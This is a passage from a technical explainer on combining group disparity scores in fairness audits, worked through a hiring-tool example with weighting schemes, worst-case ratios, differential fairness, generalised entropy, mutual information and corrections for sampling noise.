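Economists weighted pairs by the product of prevalences well before anyone audited a hiring algorithm. They wanted to measure inequality between ethnic, religious or racial groups, which they call horizontal inequality, as opposed to the vertical inequality between individuals. Stewart, Brown and Mancini (2005), in *Why Horizontal Inequalities Matter*, reviewed the available formulas and preferred two. One is the group Gini,

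$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar y}\sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, \lvert y_i - y_j\rvert ,$$

where y_i is a group's average income or schooling and ȳ is the average for the whole population. The other is the weighted coefficient of variation, the square root of the prevalence-weighted variance divided by ȳ.

With selection rates in place of incomes, the group Gini for the hiring example is 0.0925/(2 × 0.435) = 0.106, and the weighted coefficient of variation is 0.233. Like ratios of rates, both measures would stay the same if the company halved every group's selection rate. Both would change if the auditor counted rejections instead of selections. The group Gini would then be 0.082, because the overall rejection rate is 0.565.

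Stewart and colleagues found that the choice of weights can reverse a trend. They plotted income inequality between South Africa's racial groups from 1970 to 2000. After 1975, the coefficient of variation rose without population weights, while the population-weighted version and the group Gini fell. They considered the unweighted rise counterintuitive because the ratio of white to Black incomes also fell substantially. They traced the rise to the growing population share of Black South Africans, the poorest group, which held down the national average. Every group's average income grew faster than the national average.

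In the earlier hiring example, A sends 400 applicants next year, D sends 250 and every group's selection rate stays the same. The equal-weight average of the one-versus-all gaps falls from 0.1425 to 0.125, which looks like progress even though many more applicants now belong to the group with the lowest selection rate. The prevalence-weighted average rises from 0.078 to 0.1385.

The rise in the prevalence-weighted average is easy to defend if the score is supposed to reflect how many people a disparity affects. The fall in the equal-weight average is harder to defend. An auditor who chooses equal weights presumably wants a score that ignores group sizes, but the overall rate in each gap is itself a size-weighted average. Stewart and colleagues conclude that a population-weighted mean doesn't belong in an otherwise unweighted measure. To leave size out altogether, the auditor can measure each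 group from the plain average of the four rates, 0.325, or use the equal-weight mean of the pairwise gaps. The results are 0.125 and 0.217, and neither changes when the mix of applicants does. (Stewart and colleagues object that a plain average of group means gives small groups too much weight.)

Different formulas often produce similar rankings. Across 88 religiously diverse districts in Indonesia, Stewart and colleagues found correlations of 0.76 to 0.96 between different measures of group inequality in schooling. An analyst who only wanted to rank those districts would have reached similar conclusions with most of the measures.

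### What happens when a group is split

The weights determine how much the score depends on how groups are defined, such as whether "Asian" is one category or six. Suppose the tool's decisions stay the same, but the auditor splits A into two groups of 300, each with A's selection rate of 0.50, or splits D into two groups of 25, each with a rate of 0.10.

| Score | Original groups | A in two halves | D in two halves |
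|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all, equal-weight mean | 0.1425 | 0.127 | 0.181 |
| One-versus-all, prevalence-weighted | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Complement, prevalence-weighted | 0.142 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Pairs, equal-weight mean | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| Pairs, product-weighted total | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Pairs, product-weighted total divided by the weights | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, total with weight 1 − difference in prevalence | 0.860 | 1.625 | 1.425 |

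The prevalence-weighted one-versus-all score stays at 0.078 because each half of A has the same gap as A, 0.065, and half of A's weight. The product-weighted total also stays the same, because the gap between A and B becomes two gaps of the same size with half the weight each, and the new gap between the two halves of A is zero. A weight has this property only if the weight for a group with prevalence p + q equals the weight for p plus the weight for q. The only continuous formulas that satisfy this are multiples of the prevalence.

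If the product-weighted total is divided by the sum of its weights, splitting A changes the result. The two halves of A have a gap of zero and a weight of 0.09, so the pair adds nothing to the total but raises the sum of the weights from 0.2825 to 0.3725, and the average falls by about a quarter. An auditor who wants to compare this year's report with an earlier one that used coarser categories should therefore use the undivided total. The total of complement gaps weighted by prevalence also changes when A is split, because each half's complement then includes the other half. Weighting these gaps by p_g(1−p_g) instead keeps their total the same.

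Economists sometimes want the score to change when a group splits. Stewart and colleagues describe an index of social polarization, devised by Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, that is meant to be higher when the population forms a few large blocs. It resembles the group Gini, but at its usual setting it raises one of the two prevalences to the power 2.5. Splitting group A in half would cut the index by more than half. Stewart and colleagues rejected it as a measure of inequality, partly because it mixes group sizes with the distances between groups.

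The halves of a group rarely have identical selection rates. If the tool selects one half of A at 0.60 and the other at 0.40, splitting A raises the prevalence-weighted one-versus-all score from 0.078 to 0.099. If the rates are 0.55 and 0.45, the score stays at 0.078, because both halves are still above the overall rate and their gaps average to A's gap. In that case the product-weighted pairwise total still rises from 0.046 to 0.055, because it includes the gap between the halves. An auditor who suspects differences inside a large, well-treated group will therefore learn more from pairwise comparisons or squared gaps.

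Splitting a group never lowers the prevalence-weighted one-versus-all score or the product-weighted total, so finer categories tend to produce higher scores. Stewart and colleagues note the same tendency in measures of group inequality in general. Even with size weights, the scores of two tools are not directly comparable if their audits used different numbers of categories.

### Matching the weights to the base measure

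Prevalence, a group's share of all applicants, is the right size weight for selection rates because every applicant counts toward the selection rate. The weight should be the group's share of actual positives for true positive rates and its share of actual negatives for false positive rates. Otherwise the weighted average of the group rates doesn't equal the overall rate, the signed gaps don't average to zero, and the identity for squared gaps fails.

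*Reports*, in the documentation of Krasanakis and Papadopoulos's FairBench library, gives an example in which a tool selects from two men and three women. The tool correctly selected one man and correctly rejected the other. Among the women, it wrongly selected one, wrongly rejected another, and correctly rejected the third. FairBench weights each sex by its share of the five people, 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women.

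| Base measure | Men | Women | FairBench's weighted average | Rate for all five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| True positive rate | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| True negative rate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.667 |

The weighted averages are right for the selection rate and for accuracy, which cover everybody. For the true positive rate, FairBench gives 0.4, but the tool found one of the two people who deserved selection, so the overall rate is 0.5. One of those two people is a man and one is a woman, so the correct weights are 0.5 and 0.5. For the true negative rate the correct weights are 1/3 and 2/3, because one man and two women did not deserve selection. (These are averages of the base measure and not of gaps. The label "wmean" in a FairBench report is easy to mistake for a weighted disparity, but a value of 0.4 there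 could come from two groups with identical rates.)

Mismatched weights do the most harm when groups differ in the share of their members who deserve selection. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants in the hiring example were unqualified, and 40 of them belonged to D. D would make up 5% of the applicants but 10% of the people who could receive a false positive. Weighting D's gap in false positive rates by 0.05 instead of 0.10 would halve its contribution to the score.

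Kearns and colleagues weight the gap in selection rates by the subgroup's share of the population, and the gap in false positive rates by the share of the population that is in the subgroup and did not deserve selection. D's weight for false positives is therefore 0.04, since 40 of the 1,000 applicants are unqualified members of D. These weights are in the right proportion to each other, but for groups that divide up the population they add up to 0.40, the unqualified share of all applicants, instead of 1. Kearns and colleagues also describe their condition on false positives as statistical parity among the people who did not deserve selection. Within that smaller population D's weight would be 0.10, so an auditor who uses only their data has to rescale the threshold. A limit of 0.01 in the original definition corresponds to 0.025 in the smaller population.

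### Weights for groups that overlap

When groups overlap, their prevalences add up to more than 1 and some people count several times. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) faced this problem in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, which tests a way to build fairer classifiers from large language models, including ones whose internals outsiders can't inspect. One task was to detect toxic comments, and the groups were comments that mention Christianity, Judaism, Islam, Hinduism or Buddhism. A comment can mention several of these. Xian and colleagues formed a group for every combination of one or more religions, 31 in all. A comment belongs to a group if it mentions every religion in that combination, even if it also mentions others.

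They first defined an unweighted score, the largest gap in false positive rates between any two combinations. But comments that mention many religions at once are rare, and the false positive rates for them are unreliable. So for their results they used a weighted version:

$$V = \sum_I p(I,0)\,\big\lvert \text{FPR}(I) - \overline{\text{FPR}}\big\rvert .$$

Here I is a combination of religions, FPR(I) is its false positive rate, and p(I,0) is the share of all comments that belong to I and are not toxic. The reference rate is the average of the 31 false positive rates, weighted by p(I,0) with the weights scaled to add up to 1. The weights match the base measure, as in Kearns and colleagues' definition. Because the reference rate uses the same weights, the weighted signed gaps add up to zero even though the groups overlap.

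The overlap still affects the result. A comment that mentions k religions belongs to 2^k − 1 combinations, so a comment that mentions one religion counts once, one that mentions two counts three times and one that mentions five counts 31 times. In a set of 100 harmless comments, for example, 60 might mention only Christianity, 30 only Judaism and 10 both. If a filter wrongly flags 6, 6 and 5 of these, respectively, the false positive rates are 11/70 for Christianity, 11/40 for Judaism and 5/10 for the combination. The weighted average of these rates is 27/120 = 0.225, but the filter flagged only 17 of the 100 comments. The ten comments that mention both religions raise the reference because they are flagged most often and each counts three times.

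If those 100 comments are the whole dataset, the weighted score is 0.095 and the unweighted one is 0.343. Adding 900 comments that mention no religion lowers the weighted score to 0.0095, because p(I,0) is a share of the whole population, including comments that belong to none of the groups. This makes the score hard to compare across datasets. In the experiments of Xian and colleagues, the most accurate classifier had a weighted violation of 0.007 on the comments. On COMPAS, where they used the ordinary largest gap between Black and white defendants, the violation was 0.138. Those numbers alone don't show that the comment classifier was fairer. Dividing V by the sum of its weights would remove the dilution, but not the repeated counting.

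### Should small groups count for less?

Stewart and colleagues defend weighting by group size because it reflects how many people a disparity affects. They point out that without size weights, a change in the position of a group with 0.1% of the population would move the score as much as the same change for a group with 60%. Kearns and colleagues weight by size because an auditor can't reliably estimate the rate of a very small subgroup. Their definition therefore lets the auditor ignore a subgroup if it, or its complement, is a small enough part of the population. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) similarly describes the weight as relaxing the fairness condition more for smaller groups.

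Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that a size-weighted condition "may not adequately protect small subgroups", even very unfairly treated ones. The hiring example supports this objection. If the tool had selected nobody in D instead of five people, the equal-weight average of the one-versus-all gaps would have risen from 0.1425 to 0.165, and the prevalence-weighted average from 0.078 to 0.084. Selecting six more members of A would have raised the prevalence-weighted average almost as much, to 0.083.

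The prevalence-weighted average can also be unaffected by a disparity between two groups. Suppose the tool had selected the same total of 35 people from C and D, but at an equal rate of 0.233. D's members would be more than twice as likely to be selected as they are now, yet the score would still be 0.078. C and D are both below the overall rate, so the score depends only on their combined shortfall, which is 30.25 selections in either case. Squaring the gaps helps somewhat, because the size-weighted variance would fall from 0.0103 to 0.0089.

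The reliability of an estimate depends on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the population, which weakens the statistical reason for size weights. If a million people applied and 50,000 belonged to D, an auditor would know D's selection rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but D's weight would still be 0.05. Kearns and colleagues could reply that an auditor with more data can set a lower limit, but that also tightens the requirement on large groups, where it may already have been strict enough. Ferrara and colleagues, who repeat Gohar and Cheng's objection, drop the weight and test whether each group's gap could be due to chance.

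Gohar and Cheng also argue more broadly that subgroup fairness, which was meant to remedy fairness gerrymandering, risks repeating the problem if its definition discounts small intersections for mathematical convenience. They want the people affected to have a say in which groups count. They also acknowledge the drawback of measures that ignore size, such as differential fairness, which limits the ratio between the rates of every two groups, however small. In the hiring example, A's rate is five times D's, and that ratio alone determines the score. With more attributes, the groups become too small to provide enough data to estimate such ratios.

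Equal weights protect small groups better but give whoever defines the categories more influence over the score. Splitting D in two raises the equal-weight one-versus-all average from 0.1425 to 0.181. Merging C and D into an "other" category lowers it to 0.101, so a company could improve its score this way without changing any decisions. The prevalence-weighted average stays at 0.078 in both cases. Stewart and colleagues likewise consider population-weighted measures arguably less sensitive to where group boundaries lie.

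Their main reason for weighting by size doesn't carry over easily to discrimination, because D's small size doesn't weaken the complaint of a rejected applicant from D. They study group inequality largely because it can lead to violent conflict, where group size matters in its own right. They cite Daniel Posner's research on the Chewas and Tumbukas, two peoples who mobilized politically in Malawi, where they are a large part of the population, but not in Zambia, where they are a small part.

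If an auditor is concerned about one particular group, Stewart, Brown and Mancini (2010), in *Monitoring and measuring horizontal inequalities*, recommend a simple ratio of that group's result to the average or to one other group's result. They recommend this because an aggregate includes other groups and may hide the one of interest.

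## How to combine the comparisons into one number

After choosing the comparisons and their weights, an auditor still has to reduce the results to one score. In the hiring example, the results are six pairwise gaps or four gaps against the whole population. Most methods either keep the most extreme result or average all of them.

Suppose the company is considering a redesigned tool that selects 50% of A and 30% of each of B, C and D. It would select 420 people instead of 435, with 25 fewer from B, ten more from D, and no change for A and C. The table compares the two tools. A lower value is fairer in every row except the smallest ratio.

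| Reduction | Formula | Current tool | Redesigned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap | $\max r_g - \min r_g$ | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Smallest ratio | $\min r_g / \max r_g$ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Largest one-versus-all gap | $\max \lvert r_g - r\rvert$ | 0.335 | 0.12 |
| Mean pairwise gap | mean of $\lvert r_g - r_h\rvert$ | 0.217 | 0.10 |
| Prevalence-weighted mean gap | $\sum p_g \lvert r_g - r\rvert$ | 0.078 | 0.096 |
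| Between-group variance | $\sum p_g (r_g - r)^2$ | 0.0103 | 0.0096 |
| Generalised entropy (α = 2) | variance divided by $2r^2$ | 0.02715 | 0.02721 |

The redesigned tool is better on five rows, clearly worse on the prevalence-weighted mean, and worse by a hair on generalised entropy.

### The largest gap

In the current tool, group D has both the largest pairwise gap, 0.40 against A, and the largest one-versus-all gap, 0.335 against the whole population. When each person belongs to exactly one group, the largest one-versus-all gap is at least half the largest pairwise gap and no larger than it.

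To prove this, let M be the highest group rate and m the lowest. The overall rate r is a weighted average of the group rates, so it lies between m and M, and the group furthest from r must be at one of the two ends. The largest one-versus-all gap is therefore the larger of M − r and r − m. These two distances add up to M − m, so the larger one is at least half of M − m, and neither can exceed it:

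$$\tfrac12 (M-m) \;\le\; \max(M-r,\; r-m) \;\le\; M-m .$$

The largest one-versus-all gap is exactly half the largest pairwise gap when r is midway between the extremes, and it approaches the full pairwise gap when nearly everybody belongs to groups near one extreme. So if one tool's largest pairwise gap is more than twice another's, its largest one-versus-all gap must also be larger.

(The upper limit can fail when groups overlap. Suppose ten people belong only to group X, ten only to group Y and ten to both, and a tool selects just the ten who belong to both. X and Y each have a rate of 0.5, so there is no pairwise gap, but the overall rate is 0.333.)

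The largest pairwise gap and the smallest ratio are the same for any tools with the same highest and lowest group rates, regardless of how many people get the low rate. If A stays at 0.50 and D at 0.10, the largest pairwise gap is 0.40 whether B and C are both at 0.50, which leaves 50 applicants in a group with the low rate, or both at 0.10, which leaves 400. The largest one-versus-all gap does differ, but it is smaller when more applicants have the low rate, which is the wrong direction for anyone who cares about the number of people affected. It is 0.38 when only D has the low rate and 0.24 when B, C and D all do, because the low rates of B and C pull down the overall rate.

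*Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with four invented profiles, each giving the rates of four subgroups. The lowest rate is always 0.1 and the highest is always 0.9, so the largest pairwise gap gives every profile the same score. But in one profile a single subgroup stands apart from three equal ones, in another the subgroups form two blocks, and in another they are spread out. For any two of the four profiles, there are other scores that rank them in opposite orders of fairness.

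### The worst-case ratio

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) computes the base measure for every subgroup and divides the lowest value by the highest. For selection rates, this extends the four-fifths rule to any number of groups. The current tool's ratio of 0.20 and the redesigned tool's 0.60 are both below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

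One test of the ratio used a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. The test compared false negative rates, meaning the share of passing students whom the model predicted would fail. Comparing white with nonwhite students gave a ratio of 0.40, and comparing women with men gave 0.36. Across eight combinations of sex and race, the rate ranged from 0.0024 for Asian women to 0.0653 for Black men, a ratio of 0.037.

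Checking combinations uncovered a larger disparity, but 0.037 exaggerates its size. The corresponding true positive rates are 0.998 and 0.935, a ratio of 0.94, so an auditor who compared those rates would have passed the model under a four-fifths standard. Ghosh and colleagues also acknowledge that combining attributes creates very small subgroups, where an extreme rate may be due to chance.

They motivate the ratio with the work of John Rawls, the philosopher who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. The ratio fits his idea imperfectly, because it also improves when the best-off group does worse. If the company cut A's selection rate from 0.50 to 0.40, the ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.25 without helping anyone in D. The lowest group rate, 0.10, is closer to Rawls's idea.

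### Differential fairness

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, check the ratios for every outcome, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between counting selections and counting rejections. Their condition, differential fairness, requires that for every outcome y and every two groups g and h,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{P(\hat Y = y \mid g)}{P(\hat Y = y \mid h)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} .$$

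The score is the smallest ε that satisfies the condition. This ε is different from the tolerance that auditors set for other scores. To find it, the auditor divides the highest group probability by the lowest for each outcome, takes the natural logarithm, and keeps the largest result. In the hiring example, selection gives ln(0.50/0.10) = ln 5 = 1.61 and rejection gives ln(0.90/0.50) = 0.59, so ε is 1.61. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of ln(1/0.8) = 0.223.

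Counting both outcomes matters for the earlier tool that selects 98% of one group and 96% of another. The selections give an ε of only 0.02, but the rejections give ln 2, or about 0.69. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos turn differential fairness into a score they call equivalent, which is one minus the smallest ratio of selection rates. This score leaves out rejections, so the tool gets a nearly perfect 0.02.

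An ε of 1.61 means that members of one group can expect at most five times as much value on average as members of another, however people value each outcome, provided no value is negative. It also means that learning a person's outcome can change the odds that they belong to one group rather than another by a factor of at most five. For example, an applicant is 12 times as likely to come from A as from D, and a selected applicant is 60 times as likely, so learning that the tool selected someone multiplies the odds by five.

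Foulds and colleagues also proved that ε for a combination of attributes is at least as large as ε for any of those attributes alone. This is because the rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for subgroups of women, so it can't lie outside their range. In their example of university admissions, ε is 1.511 for gender and race together, 0.867 for race and 0.233 for gender. So an auditor who limits ε for the combination also limits it for each attribute. The largest pairwise gap has the same property, but the size-weighted gaps of Kearns and colleagues do not, because a large group can have a bigger weighted gap than any of its subgroups.

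If the tool selected nobody from D, ε would be infinite. Foulds and colleagues offer a smoothed version that adds a constant to the count of each outcome in each group. With a constant of 1, D's rate would be 1/52 and ε would be 3.26, so the constant largely determines ε. ε also depends on the form of the model's output. For one classifier that Foulds and colleagues trained on the Adult income data, it is 0.43 when calculated from the predicted probabilities and 1.60 when calculated from the yes-or-no decisions.

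*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the definition to other base measures, including true and false positive rates.

### From the mean to the maximum

The generalised mean connects averages and maxima. For a list of n gaps v₁ to vₙ, it is

$$M_q = \Big(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

With q = 1 this is the ordinary mean. Larger values of q give large gaps more influence, and the result approaches the largest gap as q grows. For the current tool's six pairwise gaps, the result is 0.217 at q = 1, 0.242 at q = 2, 0.336 at q = 10 and 0.40 in the limit.

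To account for group size, the auditor replaces 1/n with weights that add up to 1. (Han and colleagues print a formula with both these weights and the factor 1/n, which makes the result too small.) Weighted by prevalence, the one-versus-all gaps combine to 0.078 at q = 1 and 0.101 at q = 2. Group D contributes 21% of the sum at q = 1 and 55% at q = 2. As q goes to infinity, the result approaches D's gap of 0.335, whatever the weights.

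The between-group variance is the square of the weighted result at q = 2. For the current tool, it is 0.0103. Some papers use "variance" for a version that treats every group equally. This version sums the squared differences between each of the four rates and their plain average, then divides by K − 1. For the current tool, it gives 0.029, nearly three times the size-weighted variance.

An auditor who averages the gaps would keep the current tool, but one who squares them before averaging would choose the redesign. The ranking reverses as q rises past about 1.9. With the prevalence-weighted mean, the redesign lowers D's contribution from 0.017 to 0.006 but raises B's from 0.009 to 0.030, and A's also rises because the overall rate has fallen. Squaring gives much more weight to D's original gap of 0.335. D's contribution to the variance falls from 0.0056 to 0.0007, which outweighs the increases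 for A and B.

### How much the choice changes rankings in practice

In a 2023 survey, Han and colleagues found nine ways researchers had reduced group results to a single number. Three used gaps from the average: the largest gap, the mean gap and the variance. Two compared the highest and lowest groups, one by subtraction and the other by division. The other four were the lowest group value, the lowest ratio to the average, and the share of groups within a tolerance, measured as a gap or as a ratio.

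When a tool has more than two outcomes, such as one that guesses which of 28 professions a person has, the scores must also be combined across outcomes. Han and colleagues found three methods in use: the mean, the generalised mean with q = 2, and a score for the favorable outcome only. Ghosh and colleagues instead keep the outcome with the worst ratio.

Han and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods can change with the rule for picking a model, even when the reduction stays the same. They compared four methods for removing bias from a classifier. Each method can produce many models with different balances of accuracy and fairness, so a researcher has to pick one model per method before comparing the methods. Han and colleagues tried seven rules for picking, such as taking the most accurate model or the fairest one, and each method came first under at least one rule.

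To test how the choice of score affects which model ranks as fairest, Monnier and colleagues trained seven models on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Each model ranked fairest on at least one score. A support vector classifier ranked fairest when models were scored by their largest pairwise gap, but least fair on every score that counted gaps above a tolerance. The rankings don't show how far apart the scores were, and some subgroups contain few high earners, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

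They also generated 1,000 random sets of group rates and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely different scores agreed on the ranking of models. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Without ties, a τ of 0.49 means that two scores disagree about the order of roughly one pair of models in four. Real models don't have random group rates, so the exact figures may not apply to them, but the choice of reduction probably matters more as an auditor adds attributes.

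### Generalised entropy

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, adapted a family of measures that economists use for income inequality. Each of n people receives a benefit b, such as 1 for being selected and 0 for being rejected. With a mean benefit of μ, generalised entropy is

$$E_\alpha = \frac{1}{n\,\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\Big(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\Big)^{\alpha} - 1\Big]$$

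for any α other than 0 or 1. It splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. To find the between-group part, the auditor gives everyone their group's mean benefit. With α = 2 and selection rates, this part is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_g p_g \Big[\Big(\frac{r_g}{r}\Big)^2 - 1\Big] = \frac{\sum_g p_g (r_g - r)^2}{2r^2},$$

which is half the squared coefficient of variation. For the current tool it is 0.010275/(2 × 0.435²) = 0.027. The within-group part is 0.622, so differences between groups make up only 4% of the total. That small share says little about whether the tool is fair. With yes-or-no decisions and this definition of benefit, the total depends only on the overall selection rate, and most of it comes from selecting some members of a group and rejecting others.

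Speicher and colleagues chose these measures because they satisfy certain axioms, including the transfer principle, which requires the score to fall when benefit moves from someone better off to someone worse off without reversing their positions. When applied to groups, generalised entropy satisfies this principle but several simpler scores do not. If the current tool moved five selections from B to C, B's rate would become 0.38 and C's 0.35. The largest gaps and the prevalence-weighted mean would stay the same, while the variance would fall from 0.0103 to 0.0096 and generalised entropy from 0.027 to 0.025.

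Unlike the variance, generalised entropy also depends on the average benefit. The redesigned tool has a lower variance but selects fewer people, so its generalised entropy is very slightly higher. The definition of benefit can matter even more. Speicher and colleagues imagine two groups that contain 70% and 30% of the people who don't deserve selection. One classifier has false positive rates of 0.8 for the larger group and 0.6 for the smaller, and scores 0.06. Another has these rates swapped and scores 0.04. The paper presents this difference as an advantage of taking group size into account.

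But the size-weighted variance is 0.0084 for both classifiers. The scores differ because the paper counts correct rejections as the benefit, and the average benefit is 0.26 for one classifier and 0.34 for the other. An auditor who used false positives instead would get scores of 0.008 and 0.010, which would reverse the ranking.

### Mutual information

The team behind *Beyond Base Metric* also proposed a score that doesn't start from a list of comparisons. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, use mutual information, which measures how much knowing a person's group tells an observer about the tool's decision:

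$$I = \sum_g \sum_y P(g,y)\,\ln\frac{P(g,y)}{P(g)\,P(y)} .$$

P(g,y) is the share of people who belong to group g and receive outcome y. If the outcome doesn't depend on the group, every fraction equals 1 and the score is zero; otherwise, the score is positive. The same formula works for more than two outcomes. To use another base measure, the auditor restricts the data, for example to people who deserved selection.

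Mutual information is 0.0232 for the current tool and 0.0201 for the redesigned one, so the redesign scores as fairer. For yes-or-no decisions with small gaps, mutual information is close to the between-group variance divided by 2r(1−r). This approximation gives 0.0209 and 0.0197. Much like the variance, mutual information therefore weights groups by size and emphasizes large gaps. Unlike generalised entropy, it gives the same result whether the auditor counts selections or rejections.

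The units are hard to interpret. Dividing by the entropy of the decisions, which measures how uncertain they are before anyone knows the group, gives 0.034 for the current tool, so knowing an applicant's group removes 3.4% of the uncertainty about whether the tool will select them. *MIFair* recommends such a division when comparing different base measures, because the raw values aren't on a common scale, but it compares the raw values in its own experiments.

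Those experiments used the score as a penalty during training. With eight subgroups in the Adult data, a strong enough penalty brought every pairwise gap in selection rates below 0.2. True positive rates are calculated from high earners only, and the results for them were weaker, especially among nonwhite subgroups with little data. On a task that sorted photographs into three classes by hair color, the strongest penalty reduced the score by 96% and accuracy by at most 9.1%.

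The paper also compares its method with one that minimizes the sum of one-versus-all gaps. At the strongest setting, *MIFair*'s model had lower mutual information (0.0045 against 0.0054), but the other model had the smaller sum of gaps (0.081 against 0.191). This suggests another reversal, although the table contains at least one error. At a weaker setting, it lists the other model with a mutual information of 0.32 and a sum of gaps of 0.021. Gaps that small can't produce a mutual information near 0.32, whatever share of people the tool selects.

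### Which reduction fits which purpose

To protect the worst-off group, an auditor should use the lowest group rate together with the largest pairwise gap. If the auditor used only the gap, a company could improve its score by selecting fewer people from group A. The lowest rate is not enough by itself because it doesn't show how much better the other groups fare. For harmful outcomes such as false positives, the auditor needs the highest rate instead of the lowest.

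For criminal justice, where one subgroup may face a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, Monnier and colleagues suggest a different score, the share of pairwise gaps above a high tolerance. With many groups, this score gives little weight to a single badly treated one. One group out of fourteen appears in only 13 of the 91 pairs, so if the others are treated alike, the share can't exceed about 14% however high that group's risk is, while the largest gap keeps growing with the risk.

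The prevalence-weighted mean is the best choice for measuring total harm because it can be converted into a number of people. To equalize the group rates, the company would have to move 48 selections between groups under the redesign and 39 under the current tool. To measure broad inequality between groups, whatever their size, Monnier and colleagues suggest adding up the pairwise gaps. The mean pairwise gap is easier to compare across audits because the sum grows with the number of groups.

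For ranking models on the same data and groups, the between-group variance is a good default. It responds to every group, satisfies the transfer principle and is the same whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. But it gives small groups little weight, so it makes sense to report a maximum as well. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses two scores, a version of subgroup statistical parity for overall disparities and differential fairness for the worst gaps. However, Kearns and colleagues originally defined the subgroup score as a maximum too, so anyone who copies that pairing should check that one of the two scores is an average.

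When two suitable scores disagree about which model is fairer, the auditor has to look at the group rates themselves. In the hiring example, the auditor has to decide whether selecting 10 more applicants from D justifies selecting 25 fewer from B.

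## How to allow for sampling noise

The scores so far treat every group's rate as exact. But D's rate of 0.10 comes from 5 selections among 50 applicants, and another 50 people from the same group might have had 3 selections or 9. This variation matters only if an auditor wants to know how the tool treats the groups in general, rather than just what happened to these 1,000 people. The observed rates are then estimates, and errors in them push disparity scores upward.

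### Why a perfectly even tool scores above zero

Even if the tool's true selection rate r is 0.435 in every group, the observed rates will differ by chance. An estimate from n people has a sampling variance of r(1−r)/n, or 0.0004 for A, 0.0010 for B, 0.0025 for C and 0.0049 for D. On average, the equal-weight variance between the groups would equal the mean of these four variances, about 0.0022. The observed rates of C and D would differ by about 0.07 on average, and D's rate would fall below four-fifths of 0.435 roughly one time in nine.

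With size weights, the noise takes a simpler form. A group's sampling variance is $r(1-r)/n_g$ and its weight is $n_g/n$, so every group adds $r(1-r)/n$ to the expected score, whatever its size. The overall rate comes from the same data and partly follows the group rates, which removes one of these K terms. If $\hat r_g$ and $\hat r$ are the observed rates,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_g p_g(\hat r_g-\hat r)^2\Big]=\frac{(K-1)\,r(1-r)}{n}=\frac{3\times 0.2458}{1000}\approx 0.0007 .$$

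Weighting by group size cuts the noise to a third, but it also cuts the actual hiring tool's score from 0.0292 to 0.0103. The noise is therefore about 7% of the score with or without the weighting.

Dividing the size-weighted variance by $r(1-r)/n$ gives the standard chi-squared statistic for comparing rates, which is a quick check on whether chance could explain the whole score. If four groups have the same underlying rate, the statistic averages 3 and exceeds 7.8 one time in twenty. In the hiring example it is 41.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

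Lum and colleagues show that the upward bias affects other scores too. Their argument uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The absolute value is convex. If $Y_k$ is a group's observed rate, $\mu_k$ its true rate, and bars denote plain averages over the groups, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert Y_k-\bar Y\rvert \;\ge\; \lvert \mathbb{E}(Y_k-\bar Y)\rvert=\lvert\mu_k-\bar\mu\rvert .$$

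If a group has no true gap, an estimate that is too high or too low produces a positive gap either way, so the errors can't cancel. A similar argument applies to the largest gap from the average. Scores without a simple proof, such as the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, were tested in simulations with 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six scores examined came out too high, and the bias grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

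This can mislead an auditor who compares attributes. Suppose a spam filter is 90% accurate for every group, and the auditor has 5,000 texts, spread evenly over 15 age groups and evenly over 40 languages. Noise alone gives an expected variance of 0.00027 by age and 0.00072 by language. The filter would appear to treat languages less evenly than age groups only because there are more languages.

### Subtracting the noise from the variance

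For the variance, the size of the bias has an exact formula. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the sampling variance of group k's rate. The expected value of $Y_k^2$ is $\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2$, and the expected value of $\bar Y^2$ is $\bar\mu^2+\sum_k\sigma_k^2/K^2$. Putting these into the definition of the variance gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2\Big]=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2+\frac1K\sum_k\sigma_k^2 .$$

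The last term is the bias. Lum and colleagues estimate each $\sigma_k^2$ as $Y_k(1-Y_k)/n_k$ and subtract the average of these estimates from the variance, a correction that the statistician William Cochran introduced in 1954 for combining experiments. In the hiring example, the four estimates are 0.0004, 0.0010, 0.0021 and 0.0018, with an average of 0.0013, so the variance falls from 0.0292 to 0.0278. For the redesigned tool, which selects 50% of A and 30% of everyone else, the variance falls from 0.0100 to 0.0081. The correction removes 5% of the first variance and 19% of the second, mostly because the uncorrected variance is smaller for the redesigned tool.

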